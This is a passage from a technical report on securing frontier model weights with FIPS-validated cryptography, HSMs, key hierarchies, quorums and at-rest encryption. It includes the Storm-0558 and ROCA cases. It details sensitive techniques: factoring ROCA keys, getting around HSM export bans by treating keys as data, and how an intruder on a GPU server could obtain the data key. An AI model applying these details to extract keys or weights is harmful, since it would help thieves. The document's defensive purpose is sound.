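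NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* site (2016, kept up to date) includes certificate 5581 for the Go Cryptographic Module, which serves programs written in Go. The certificate's caveat excludes any assurance about keys that come from outside the module. When a GPU server receives a data key from an HSM, the evidence for that key's strength therefore has to come from the module that generated it.

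### A match and a near miss

The December 2023 security policy lists twelve tested environments for the OpenSSL provider. Eight run Ubuntu, Debian, FreeBSD or Windows 10 on one model of Dell laptop, and four are on Apple Mac Minis, so none is a data-centre server. Each system appears twice, with and without the processor's cryptographic instructions.

Suppose the developer uses the Dell laptop as its transfer station and an ordinary rack server for storage.

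| | Security policy | Transfer station | Storage server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider version | 3.1.2 | 3.1.2 | 3.1.8 |
| Operating system | Ubuntu Server 22.04.1, among others | Ubuntu Server 22.04.1 | Ubuntu Server 24.04 |
| Hardware | Dell Inspiron 7591 with Intel i7-8550U, among others | The same model and processor | Rack server with an Intel Xeon |
| Nonces for GCM encryption | Generated inside the module | Generated inside the module | Set by the storage program from each piece's number |
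| Result | | Match | Near miss |

The storage server has newer software and more suitable hardware, but it fails on every row. The version is the easiest problem to fix. The provider is a separate file, so the developer can install the 3.1.2 provider and keep a newer version of the rest of OpenSSL.

The operating system and hardware are more a matter of judgement. Under certain conditions, NIST lets users move a software module to a similar environment and keep its validation. Hurst notes that even then, the module is running outside the configuration that the laboratory tested. An assessor may accept this, but the developer should record it as a port, not an exact match.

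Vendors can also add environments to a certificate. wolfSSL, which makes a competing library, added 25 to its certificate 4718 in May 2025. NIST recorded an update to the OpenSSL certificate in November 2025, so a buyer should use the policy that NIST currently links, which may list more systems than the 2023 version.

The OpenSSL policy forbids importing a nonce for GCM encryption in approved mode, so the storage program can't use the piece number as the nonce. That method is still cryptographically sound if each checkpoint has its own data key and nobody encrypts a piece twice with it. The program can comply by having the provider generate a random nonce of at least 96 bits for each piece and storing it beside the ciphertext. The restriction doesn't apply to decryption, which requires the program to supply the original nonce.

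### Installation and approved mode

Even the validated version can be installed or configured incorrectly. OpenSSL 3.1.2 does not build the FIPS provider by default. The security policy also requires four settings, which enforce minimum key strengths, among other things. Installation writes a configuration file containing a checksum of the provider, and the policy forbids copying this file between machines.

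That last rule is easy to break in a data centre, where administrators often set up one server and clone it hundreds of times. After cloning, the developer should run the provider's installation step on every GPU server, and can use a script to do so.

A program also has to use the FIPS provider once it is installed. OpenSSL can load its ordinary cryptographic code at the same time, and a program that doesn't specifically request FIPS algorithms may get the ordinary ones. Even with the FIPS provider, calling an algorithm that the security policy doesn't allow takes the module out of approved mode.

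HSMs have a similar setting, called FIPS mode. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a security blog article, repeats an unnamed sales engineer's claim that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs turn this mode off. One person's estimate is weak evidence for that figure, but the setting is still worth checking because the check takes little effort and an HSM with FIPS mode off isn't operating as a validated module.

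The policy also limits what its owner can claim about network links. The laboratory tested the algorithms and key derivation that TLS uses, but not the TLS protocol itself, which is outside the provider. The link between the two sites is therefore accurately described as "TLS using a validated module", not "validated TLS".

### Active, historical and revoked certificates

A certificate's status determines what a federal agency may do with the module:

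| Status | New systems | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Allowed | Allowed |
| Historical | Not to be included | Allowed if the agency accepts the risk |
| Revoked | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Certificates normally stay active for five years, or two if the CMVP issued them under its faster interim process. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* schedules all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list on 22 September 2026, so 21 September was the last day agencies could choose them for new systems.

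NIST's general pages describe this move only in advance. The April 2026 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* states what the CMVP "will" do after 21 September. Ivezic's article, published on 21 September and revised two days later, treats the change as going ahead on schedule. A buyer who needs confirmation for a particular module should check the status on its certificate.

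Agencies should choose FIPS 140-3 modules for new systems. For existing systems, NIST tells agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements become available, and supports buying more of them. An agency that does so has to make a risk management decision about whether to keep the module or replace it.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists two FIPS 140-2 certificates, 4282 and 4811, for versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, both with an end date of 21 September 2026. A correctly configured server running version 3.0.9 stopped being suitable for new federal systems the next day, although its software had not changed. The modules keep running, as Allison observes, so a server can go on reporting that FIPS mode is enabled long after the module's certificate has become historical.

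A certificate can also become historical before its end date. In a December 2017 notice, listed in *Archived Notices*, NIST announced that active modules using older methods of AES or triple-DES key wrapping would move to the historical list. In envelope encryption, such a change could affect the HSMs that wrap the data keys while leaving the storage server's module active. If a module relies on another module, its certificate becomes historical when the other module's certificate reaches its end date.

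Some rule changes do not have this effect. Certificate 4985 includes key generation for DSA, an old signature algorithm. In February 2024, NIST stopped accepting new modules that offered it in approved mode, but chose not to move existing certificates to the historical list for offering it. The developer should therefore check the certificate's status directly, perhaps every quarter and before each audit, rather than infer it from the rules.

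### Claims that fall short

"FIPS compliant" is the most common doubtful claim, partly because vendors disagree about what it means. NIST takes it to mean only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard. SafeLogic's *Secure Your OpenSSL Applications with FIPS 140-3 Validated Software* uses the term for a product that contains another company's validated module. The cryptography has been tested under SafeLogic's definition but may not have been under NIST's, and a certificate number resolves the ambiguity.

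A certificate in a company's own name doesn't by itself show that the module was tested for that company's use. SafeLogic, which sells validated software, presents it as evidence of such testing and reserves "validated" for companies that have one. But according to Hurst, OpenSSL offers vendors a rebranded version of certificate 5586, which gives them a certificate in their own name by reusing the validation of the unchanged 3.5.9 provider.

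"FIPS inside" usually means that a product includes a validated module. Suppose a backup tool uses the OpenSSL provider for its network connection but its own code to encrypt files. The claim would be true even though unvalidated code would encrypt all 2 TB of the checkpoint. NIST's letter is a good defence because the vendor would have to state that the validated module also encrypts the files.

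wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Available Now* uses "FIPS ready" to mean that a customer has included the FIPS code and follows practices such as running self-tests at start-up. This can be useful preparation for validation, but the resulting build has no certificate.

Some vendors point to NIST's public list of modules under test. A listing shows only that a laboratory has the module and doesn't mean the module has passed. At this stage the CMVP has no detailed information about the module and doesn't know when the laboratory will submit its report.

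Patched versions cause more trouble for honest vendors. When OpenSSL received certificate 4282, Tom.III, a user on its mailing list, noticed that the documents named version 3.0.0, while the current release was 3.0.7. He asked whether he could use the 3.0.0 provider with the 3.0.7 library. OpenSSL's *README FIPS* tells users who need validation to build the provider only from versions with a certificate, since the project can't validate every minor release.

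Most OpenSSL patches don't change the FIPS provider. By August 2026, OpenSSL had listed 57 vulnerabilities since the release of version 3.1.2. Only six were in the FIPS provider, and one of those affected only version 3.6. None of the six involved AES-GCM or AES Key Wrap, so they didn't put the encrypted checkpoint at risk.

One vulnerability could matter for the network link, however. It lets an attacker learn about a private key by timing signatures made with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve algorithm. The OpenSSL project recommends not using the provider for these signatures where an attacker could be running in the same data centre. That likely applies to the developer if the second site belongs to a cloud company with other customers. The developer could keep the validated version and authenticate the link with RSA signatures instead.

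Version 3.1.8 fixes the flaw, but certificate 4985 does not cover its provider. OpenSSL decides case by case whether to ask the CMVP to add a fixed version to an existing certificate. Until the CMVP adds one, describing the module in use as "validated, with security patches" may be false, because the validated version and the patched version are different.

### What validation proves

The independent testing behind a certificate gives a buyer evidence about behavior that is hard to judge from outside, such as how a module handles keys and responds to failures.

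The OpenSSL provider runs self-tests when a program loads it. It computes a cryptographic checksum of its own file to detect changes, then encrypts and decrypts known data with several algorithms, including AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. If a test fails, the provider stops working until the program reloads it. Without these tests, a damaged AES routine could write terabytes of ciphertext that nobody could decrypt.

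The security policy also describes how keys enter and leave the provider and how the provider erases them. The provider keeps keys only in memory, so the developer knows that other software must have stored any data key on disk. An unvalidated product may behave just as well, but its documentation often doesn't cover these details.

Validation covers less than buyers tend to assume. NIST doesn't assess a module's supply chain or its vendor's reputation and ownership. In 2018 it warned that agencies still couldn't use a validated product if a new law barred them from dealing with the company. NIST also doesn't verify vendors' descriptions of their modules. More seriously, some modules that passed the tests later turned out to have severe flaws.

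### ROCA

The best-known case is ROCA, a flaw that Masaryk University researchers found in Infineon's chip library. It became public in October 2017, after manufacturers had put the chips in identity cards, laptops and security tokens.

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. For a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 bits and should be close to random. The Infineon library, apparently to save time on slow chips, built its primes in this form:

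$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

Here *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, a number of about 971 bits. It is the same for every 2048-bit key, so only the small number *k* and the exponent *a* vary. Together they allow roughly 2^300 combinations, far too many to try one by one, but the regular structure makes a better attack possible.

The researchers used Coppersmith's method, which can recover a prime from partial information about it, in this case its remainder after division by a large enough number. They replaced *M* with a smaller divisor of *M*, which left about 2³⁴ possible remainders for a 2048-bit key. For each guess, they ran the method and checked whether it produced a factor of *N*. They estimated the worst case at about 140 processor-years, which would have cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing at the time. The work is easy to split across machines, so it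 can be finished quickly.

An attacker needs only the public key. The same structure also appears in *N*, so the attacker can quickly calculate whether a key is vulnerable before spending money to attack it.

Ordinary correctness tests do not reveal the flaw, because the method does produce primes and the keys encrypt, decrypt and sign correctly. A ROCA key also passes a common self-test in which the module uses a new private key and checks the result with the matching public key. To find the flaw, a tester would have to examine the method for choosing primes or study many keys for patterns, as the researchers did.

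ROCA could expose the weights if the developer sent the AES data key to its second site encrypted under an affected RSA key, even though it would not weaken the AES key itself, which has no primes. An attacker who had copied the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted data key could factor *N*, recover the data key and decrypt all 2 TB. The 40,000 dollar cost would be trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. Replacing the RSA key afterwards would protect future checkpoints but not the copy the attacker already has.

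### Validation as a floor

Besides ROCA, the 808bits article cites a line of YubiKey security tokens whose FIPS self-tests caused a flaw. The tests left predictable data in memory that the token then used as random values just after start-up, so the certified model was weaker than the consumer version. The article also cites Dual_EC_DRBG, an approved random number generator that cryptographers suspected of containing a deliberate back door. Because the problem was in the algorithm itself, a module could implement it exactly as required and still be unsafe. NIST eventually withdrew it.

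In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, reports that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities her team matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after certification. This implies that the rest were already public, which is perhaps more worrying, though only about 89 percent of the matches are correct. Most of the team's data concerns Common Criteria, a separate certification scheme for whole products, so the figures may not carry over to FIPS 140-3.

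Bakhtina also found that products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. This is some reason to pay for a more thorough evaluation. The figures don't include similar products without certificates, so they can't show whether certification reduces the number of flaws.

The usual reply, which 808bits accepts despite its criticism, is that validation is a minimum requirement for purchases, and that seems right. ROCA is a reason to doubt that certified products are free of serious flaws, but not a reason to prefer untested ones, which could have the same flaw as well as simpler ones that testing catches. The developer should require a certificate where suitable modules exist and then follow security notices for each module on its list. It should also know which keys each module generated, so that it can find and replace the affected ones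 the same day if another flaw like ROCA emerges.

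## Creating keys and deciding who can use them

A certificate covers how a module generates, wraps and erases keys, but the developer still has to decide which keys to create, who can ask for them and when to replace them. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57) is the standard guidance on these decisions, and its current edition is Revision 5, from 2020. A draft of the sixth revision (Barker and Barker, 2025) adds a section on storing keys, but Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, advises organisations to follow Revision 5 until the new one is final.

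### The hierarchy for the example checkpoint

Each site has its own wrapping key, and both wrapping keys protect the same data key:

```
SITE 1                              SITE 2

Wrapping key 1 (stays in HSM)       Wrapping key 2 (stays in HSM)
        |                                   |
        | unwraps                           | unwraps
        v                                   v
Data key (stored as 40 bytes)       Same data key (stored as 40 bytes)
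        |                                   |
        | decrypts                          | decrypts
        v                                   v
Checkpoint (2 TB of ciphertext)     Identical copy (2 TB of ciphertext)
```

NIST's general rule is that each key should have a single purpose, so the wrapping keys should encrypt only other keys. NIST also wants the theft of any one key to expose as little data as possible, which is a good reason to give every checkpoint its own data key. The extra keys take up almost no storage, since a hundred checkpoints need a hundred wrapped keys, or 4,000 bytes, at each site.

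The HSM never handles the weights because it would be far too slow. If it could encrypt 100 MB per second, one pass over the checkpoint would take about five and a half hours, and loading the whole model through it onto a hundred GPU servers would take 23 days. With a data key, each server sends the HSM 40 bytes and does the bulk decryption on its own processor. HSMs handle small requests like this easily. Utimaco gives a top speed of 40,000 RSA signatures per second for its Se-Series, and an RSA signature takes much more arithmetic than unwrapping an AES key.

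### Generating and distributing keys

A random bit generator starts from a seed, a short string of unpredictable bits that usually comes from electrical noise, and expands it into as many bits as the module needs. If the seed has only 32 bits of uncertainty, an attacker can try all 4.3 billion possibilities, even if the key is 256 bits long. NIST therefore calls for approved generators and requires operators to destroy each seed immediately after use.

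The OpenSSL provider relies on the calling program for its seed, but an HSM normally has its own noise source. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), for example, covers a plug-in HSM whose generator takes 256 bits of entropy input and whose noise source has a separate entropy certificate. The developer therefore has better evidence of the data key's entropy if the HSM generates the key than if the storage server does. The HSM then returns one copy of the key encrypted under the wrapping key, for long-term storage, and another encrypted under a key that the server's own module holds, so that the server can start encrypting.

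To send the data key to the second site, the first HSM encrypts it for the second HSM, which decrypts it internally and wraps it under its own wrapping key. Nobody at either site sees the key. NIST recommends confirming that both sites have the same key. With AES-GCM, the second site can do this easily by decrypting one piece of the checkpoint and checking its tag.

NIST advises keeping a key in plaintext for as short a time as possible while it is in use, preventing people from viewing it, and recording each access. A GPU server should therefore erase the data key once it has loaded the weights. Most accesses happen automatically, when a server restarts or a new one joins the cluster. According to Barker and Barker, a device can own and use a key, but a human sponsor is responsible for managing it. In the example, the developer would name one person for each group of servers that can unwrap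 the data key.

### Rotation and theft

The cryptoperiod is the time during which a key is authorised for use. For symmetric keys, NIST divides it into a period for encrypting and a period for decrypting, which can last longer. NIST recommends that a key used to encrypt a large volume of data quickly do so for only about a day or a week, and that decryption end no more than three years after encryption does. These limits suit a checkpoint's data key, which encrypts 2 TB once and afterwards only decrypts it. A wrapping key that protects a small number of keys can wrap new ones for up to two years and unwrap them for up to three more. NIST describes these figures as rough guidelines.

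Rotating a wrapping key is quick. The HSM rewraps each data key inside its boundary, and the 2 TB of ciphertext stays as it is because the data key hasn't changed. The developer can delete the old wrapping key once nothing depends on it. The "rotation" feature in many cloud services does only part of this. It uses a new key for future requests and keeps the old one to unwrap existing data keys, so a thief who has the old wrapping key can still unwrap those data keys.

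Theft requires more work:

| Event | Data key | The 2 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rotation of a wrapping key | Wrap the same key again | No change |
| Theft of the data key | Generate a new one | Re-encrypt every copy |
| Theft of a wrapping key | Treat every data key it wrapped as stolen | Re-encrypt every copy |
| End of the data key's cryptoperiod | Generate a new one | Re-encrypt or delete every copy |

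Rewrapping a stolen data key does not help, because the thief already has the key itself. Nor does it help after the theft of a wrapping key if the thief could also have copied the wrapped data keys, which are usually stored beside the ciphertext. At one gigabyte per second, re-encrypting the weights under a new data key takes about 33 minutes for a single 2 TB copy and about four and a half days for a hundred checkpoints at two sites. Finding every backup and transport drive that still holds the old ciphertext is harder. Re-encryption cannot protect the weights if the thief already has both the key and the old ciphertext.

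NIST requires an organisation to revoke a compromised key and stop encrypting with it. It allows limited use of the key to decrypt existing data, which the developer must do to re-encrypt that data. NIST also requires a written recovery plan, which should include an inventory of keys, the people to notify, the people who will do the work and the method for issuing new keys. Without an inventory, the developer could spend the first days after a theft working out which checkpoints the key protected.

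The replacement key must be independent of the old one. Some systems compute each new key from the last one. NIST calls this key update and forbids it in federal applications. Anyone who had stolen one key and knew the method could calculate all the later ones.

### How an HSM protects a key

An HSM attaches rules to each key it holds. The developer marks the wrapping key as non-exportable and limits it to wrapping and unwrapping. When a GPU server asks for the data key, this happens:

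1. The server opens an encrypted connection and proves its identity.
2. The HSM checks that this server may use the wrapping key to unwrap.
3. It decrypts the 40 bytes internally. AES Key Wrap adds eight bytes to the 32-byte key, and these let the HSM detect a wrapped key that someone has altered.
4. It encrypts the data key for the server's module, returns it and logs the request.

The fourth step is necessary on many Level 3 devices. The nShield 5s, for example, does not allow import or export of secret keys in plain form. Developers can get around such a rule by having the HSM encrypt the data key as if it were ordinary data. The HSM will later decrypt it the same way, and the ban on exporting keys will not apply. Only the connection's encryption then protects the key on its way to the server.

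Role separation divides control of the HSM among several people. One administrator might create accounts, another might manage keys, and an auditor might only read the logs. The servers can use the wrapping key but can't change the rules for its use. Ideally, the person who grants access to a key can't also use it, so secretly stealing the data key takes at least two people.

Level 3 strengthens several of these protections:

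| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Leaves visible evidence | Opening a cover makes the device erase its keys, or a hard coating makes entry likely to destroy it |
| Operators | Prove that they hold a role | Prove their individual identity |
| Keys entering or leaving | May pass in plain form through shared ports | Must be encrypted or use a trusted channel, with plain keys split into parts |
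| Extreme voltage or temperature | No special protection | The device has protection or passes a test |

Identity-based authentication is probably the most useful Level 3 addition for protecting weights, because a Level 2 log might show only that "an administrator" exported a key. Physical protection matters more when the HSM is in somebody else's building. On the nShield 5s, the cryptographic boundary encloses a heat sink and the hard potting material that covers the circuit board.

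The nShield 5s has an overall Level 3 rating, but Entrust marks non-invasive security as not applicable, so the rating is not evidence that the device resists an attacker who measures its power use. The developer should restrict physical access to its HSMs even if they are tamper-resistant.

The nShield 5s needs a set-up command to select FIPS Level 3 mode, and an operator can confirm the setting with a status command. After set-up, nobody can switch the device to a non-compliant mode without erasing its unprotected keys. This makes it hard for an administrator to weaken the HSM unnoticed while it holds the wrapping key.

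### Validation status of the main HSMs

NIST's list of modules in process, dated 30 November 2026, includes many of the best-known HSMs. A product can be on this list and still hold an active certificate, because vendors also submit new versions. The table combines the list with information from the vendors.

| HSM | Form | FIPS 140-3 status |
|---|---|---|
| Thales TCT Luna T7 | Card, network device and hosted service | Level 3, certificate 5450 |
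| Thales Luna K7 | HSM module | Submission under review |
| Entrust nShield 5s | Card, also built into network devices | Level 3 in its 2026 security policy; submission under review |
| Utimaco Se-Series | HSM shared by up to 31 tenants | Level 3 with the validated firmware |
| Utimaco CSe | Tamper-active HSM | Laboratory dealing with CMVP comments |
| IBM 4770-001 | Card | Two submissions under review |
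| AWS Key Management Service HSM | Behind Amazon's cloud key service | Two submissions under review, one awaiting resubmission |
| Marvell LS2 | HSM family, used by cloud providers | Laboratory dealing with CMVP comments |
| Securosys Primus | Network HSM | Laboratory dealing with CMVP comments |
| Futurex GSP4000 | HSM | Waiting for review to begin |

The Luna T7 is the clearest choice for a buyer who needs a certificate now. ExecutiveBiz reports that Thales TCT builds it into its network HSM and its hosted service. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* (2026) gives the validated version as 7.15.1, released in August 2026, so a device with older firmware may need an upgrade. Utimaco's customers can also get its validated version through a firmware upgrade, without replacing the hardware.

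Both FIPS 140-3 submissions for IBM's card were still under review ten weeks after its FIPS 140-2 certificate reached its end date. During a gap like this, an agency can't rely on the old certificate for a new system.

Cloud customers have less control over HSM and firmware versions because the provider decides when to replace or update them. Customers also may not know which device handles a given request. A developer that needs validated cryptography should ask the provider for the number of the certificate that covers its region and type of key, and for notice before the certificate changes.

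### Who holds the keys in a cloud

If the second site belongs to a cloud provider, the developer has five main options for key custody. The last column shows which of them meet SC-12(6), the enhancement on physical control of keys.

| Arrangement | Control over the wrapping key | Whom the developer must trust | Meets SC-12(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider creates and uses it automatically | The provider's staff, software and login system | No |
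| Customer-managed in the provider's HSM | The developer sets permissions, and the provider enforces them | The same, though the developer can disable the key and inspect its log | No |
| Imported | The developer generates it and gives the provider a copy | The same, except for the key's generation | No, as the provider has a working copy |
| Held outside the cloud | The provider's storage service sends each unwrap request to an outside HSM | The provider while it has the data key, and any company that runs the outside HSM | Yes for the wrapping key, if the developer has the HSM |
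| Developer's own HSMs and encryption software | The developer encrypts the files before upload | Its own staff and suppliers, plus the provider if the site runs the model | Yes |

Provider-managed keys, like disk encryption, protect the data on a stolen drive but do little against an intruder whose account can read the files. Customer-managed keys improve on this because the developer can deny an account use of the key even if it has permission to read the files, and can inspect a log of the key's use. Both kinds of key depend on the provider's software applying permissions correctly.

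A developer that imports its own key knows how the key was generated and keeps a spare in case the provider loses its copy. But importing gives the developer less control than it may seem to, because once the key is in the provider's HSM, it works like any other customer-managed key there. Deleting the developer's original copy doesn't protect the key from a dishonest provider or an attacker who has broken into the provider's systems.

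Holding the wrapping key outside the cloud lets the developer stop the provider from unwrapping more data keys, but the provider can still use any it has already received. A strict assessor could say that SC-12(6) covers those keys too. Keeping the wrapping key outside also adds a point of failure, because the GPU servers can't load the model after a restart if the link to the outside HSM is down.

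The developer's own HSMs and encryption software suit a backup site best. At a site that serves the model, the machines must have access to the data key under any custody arrangement, but the developer can limit its release to machines that pass attestation.

More control over the keys doesn't always make the weights safer. A large provider has specialist staff and spare HSMs in several buildings, while a small developer might have one HSM and one person who understands it. For a frontier model, I expect keeping the wrapping key from the provider to be worth the expense, but only if the developer can run the HSMs reliably.

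### Quorums

A quorum rule requires *m* out of *n* authorised people to approve an action. Under a 3 of 5 rule, three insiders must collude to misuse the key, and three absences lock everyone out because only two people remain to approve. In general, misuse takes *m* insiders and a lockout takes *n* − *m* + 1 absences. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *m* in a group of fixed size makes collusion harder but lockout easier.

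The last column assumes that each person has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable:

| Rule | Insiders who must collude | Absences that cause a lockout | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.3% |

A 3-of-5 rule is a sensible starting point. The risk of lockout is higher than the table shows if all five people work in one office or travel to the same conference. Collusion may also be easier if one manager can pressure three of them. An attacker who steals three people's login devices needs no collusion, so the five should keep these devices in separate places.

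HSMs can enforce a quorum by waiting for *m* approvals before they act. The key stays inside the device throughout. For backups, the developer can instead split a key into shares with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For 3 of 5, software picks random numbers *a* and *b* and forms a curve from the secret *s*:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2 \pmod p$$

Here *p* is a prime larger than the secret. The five people receive *f*(1) to *f*(5). Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, its value at zero. Two points reveal nothing about *s*, because every possible secret fits them equally well. The weakness is that the machine used to combine three shares then has the whole key, so the three people should combine them inside an HSM.

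Quorums work for rare actions, such as exporting a wrapping key, restoring a backup, or changing the list of servers that can unwrap the data key, but not for everyday loading, because a GPU server that restarts at night can't wait for three people to approve. The list of servers therefore needs as much protection as the key. If one administrator can add a server, they can get the data key without asking the other four.

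In an emergency, one person on duty should be able to disable a key immediately, because the developer can re-enable it later. Destroying a key is permanent and should still require the full quorum.

### Backup, loss and destruction

If the developer loses every copy of the data key, it can no longer decrypt the model's weights. It would have to train the model again unless some GPU servers were still running it, in which case it might be able to save a new copy from their memory. NIST counts the deletion of a key as a type of compromise.

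NIST permits backups of both data keys and wrapping keys, and lets the organisation decide case by case whether it needs them. The keys protecting a frontier model's weights clearly need backups. The two-site hierarchy gives some protection because each site can recover the data key without the other, but it doesn't help if the same administrator can delete both wrapping keys or if a faulty update disables both HSMs. A third copy of each wrapping key should be kept offline, in a backup HSM or as Shamir shares, under different people's control.

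The developer should test recovery at least once a year. A useful test starts with a blank HSM, restores the wrapping key with the real quorum, unwraps a data key and decrypts part of a checkpoint. Unlike just checking that the backup exists, this will show whether someone has left the company with a share, forgotten a PIN or stored a backup that the current firmware can't read.

Backups also make destruction harder. To destroy a data key, the developer has to erase its wrapped copies at both sites, in backups and on any transport drives, or destroy all the wrapping keys that could open them. Ordinary deletion may leave the key on the disk or in memory. NIST notes that erasing a key can require overwriting it several times, and that a key held in memory for a long time can become "burned in". This is less of a concern if the key has never existed unwrapped outside a module.

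Cloud services often wait several days or weeks before carrying out an order to destroy a key, which gives the developer time to notice a mistake or a malicious request. The key still exists during this delay, so the developer should record the date it was destroyed, not the date of the order.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

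The stolen key signed tokens, which give users access to their accounts after they log in. Anyone with the key could create a token for any consumer account, and a programming error by Microsoft also let these tokens open business and government accounts. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

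Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its business login system replaced keys automatically, but staff had to replace them by hand in the older consumer system. After this manual work contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped it completely. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. The Board concluded that Microsoft would have prevented this if it had kept replacing keys by hand, automated the process, or had an alert that led to the key's removal.

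Microsoft learned of the theft only after the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail in June 2023, using a detection rule that its own staff had written. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. This case fits the warning in NIST's guidance that "the worst form of key compromise is one that is not detected".

Nobody has established how the key got out. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations. In September 2023, it said publicly that the most likely source was a crash report containing the key, which the group could have accessed through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft later found that it had no evidence of such a report, but did not correct its statement until March 2024. It also lacked logs showing who took the key or when.

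The Board recommended storing keys in isolated systems, with HSMs where feasible. Keeping the key non-exportable in an HSM would have blocked many of the ways it could have been stolen, including through a crash report from an ordinary server. An intruder might still have been able to ask the HSM to sign forged tokens, but each forgery would have required a separate request that Microsoft could log. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at the largest scale and said the main aim should be isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

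The Board also recommended frequent, automatic rotation, for example every month. Rotation helps more with signing keys, because a retired key no longer gives access to accounts, than with data keys, because a thief can still use an old key to decrypt any old ciphertext they have. For model weights, monthly rotation is therefore most valuable for the credentials that servers use to reach the HSM. NIST cautions that frequent changes can increase risk when people make them by hand, as in Microsoft's outage. Developers should automate the process before they shorten the interval.

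The Board told cloud providers to log all access to keys, analyse the logs continuously and keep them for at least two years after a key expires. This advice applies directly to weights. A wrapping key with the full five-year cryptoperiod would need seven years of logs.

The Board found that government compliance rules did not consistently require sound key management, and it asked NIST to update SP 800-53 to better cover cloud login systems. The August 2025 release did not change the controls on keys, so a developer could still meet SC-12 with written rules that let an old key stay active and set no alert for its age.

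### Requests from authorised callers

An HSM will unwrap the data key for any caller that presents valid credentials and has permission. It can't detect whether an intruder has taken over the server that sent the request. In the example, an attacker who controls one GPU server can request the data key in the normal way, decrypt the checkpoint and copy it out. The attacker doesn't need to open the HSM, export the wrapping key or get approval from three people.

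If the HSM relied on the developer's ordinary login system, an attacker who stole that system's signing key, in a theft like Storm-0558's, could forge a pass for an authorised server, and the HSM would accept it. Each server should therefore prove its identity with a separate key kept in its own security chip. An intruder who controlled a server could still use its key, but could not easily copy it to another machine.

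Monitoring helps, though less than it does for most secrets. If 200 servers each restart once a week, the HSM should receive about 29 unwrap requests a day, and a sudden rise should trigger an alert. But a thief needs only one request, which may look exactly like one from a restarting server. The 2 TB transfer afterwards is easier to spot, so the developer should watch outgoing network traffic as closely as the HSM's log.

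The developer can also limit how much one request reveals. Each server should have permission to unwrap only the data keys for the model it runs, not those for older checkpoints or models still in training. If one copy of the model is split across eight servers, the developer can encrypt each server's 250 GB under a different data key. An intruder on one server would then get only an eighth of the weights, which is not a working model. The developer would have to manage eight data keys instead of one and update the permissions whenever a server switched to a different part of the model.

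## Encrypting weights in storage

A developer can encrypt a checkpoint file before uploading it, or rely on encryption in the storage service, the disk volume, or the drive. All four methods count as "encryption at rest" because they leave ciphertext on the disk. They protect against different kinds of theft because, with each, the plaintext appears in a different place.

| Layer | Where the plaintext appears | Thief with a stolen drive | Storage administrator | Cloud operator | Intruder on a running GPU server |
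|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | Everywhere outside the drive | Stopped, if the drive has locked | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Disk volume | On the server that mounts the volume | Stopped | Stopped, if the disks belong to a separate storage system | Not stopped, if it also runs that server | Not stopped |
| Storage service | Inside the service and on every machine that downloads the file | Stopped | Depends on who can use the key | Not stopped | Not stopped |
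| File before upload | Only on machines that have the data key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if it runs none of those machines | Not stopped |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data in its own controller, so it uses none of the server's processor time. Many of these drives arrive with no password set, and until one is set they decrypt data for anyone who plugs them in. A password protects the data only once the drive has lost power. Opal, the usual specification for such drives, is meant to protect data after "a power cycle and subsequent deauthentication" (quoted in *XTS mode revisited*, Brož and Sedláček, 2025).

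With volume encryption, such as BitLocker on Windows or LUKS on Linux, the server encrypts the data before it reaches the disk. If the disks are in a separate storage array, the array's administrator sees only ciphertext. A storage service, such as a cloud provider's file store, encrypts the data after receiving it, so the service's operator handles the plaintext on every upload and download, even if the developer manages the key.

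Only file encryption keeps the storage operator out, and only while the data key stays off the operator's machines. No layer stops an intruder on a GPU server that is allowed to load the model. For the example checkpoint, it is sensible to encrypt the file before upload and also turn on drive or volume encryption on every machine that handles weights. The second layer adds little overhead and covers temporary files and stray copies that file encryption misses. Each layer uses its own cryptographic module and needs its own certificate.

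### AES-XTS, the mode for disks

Drives and volumes mostly use AES in XTS mode. A disk stores data in sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the encrypted sector has to be exactly as long as the original. XTS encrypts block *j* of sector *N* like this:

$$T = \alpha^{j} \cdot E_{K_2}(N), \qquad C = T \oplus E_{K_1}(P \oplus T)$$

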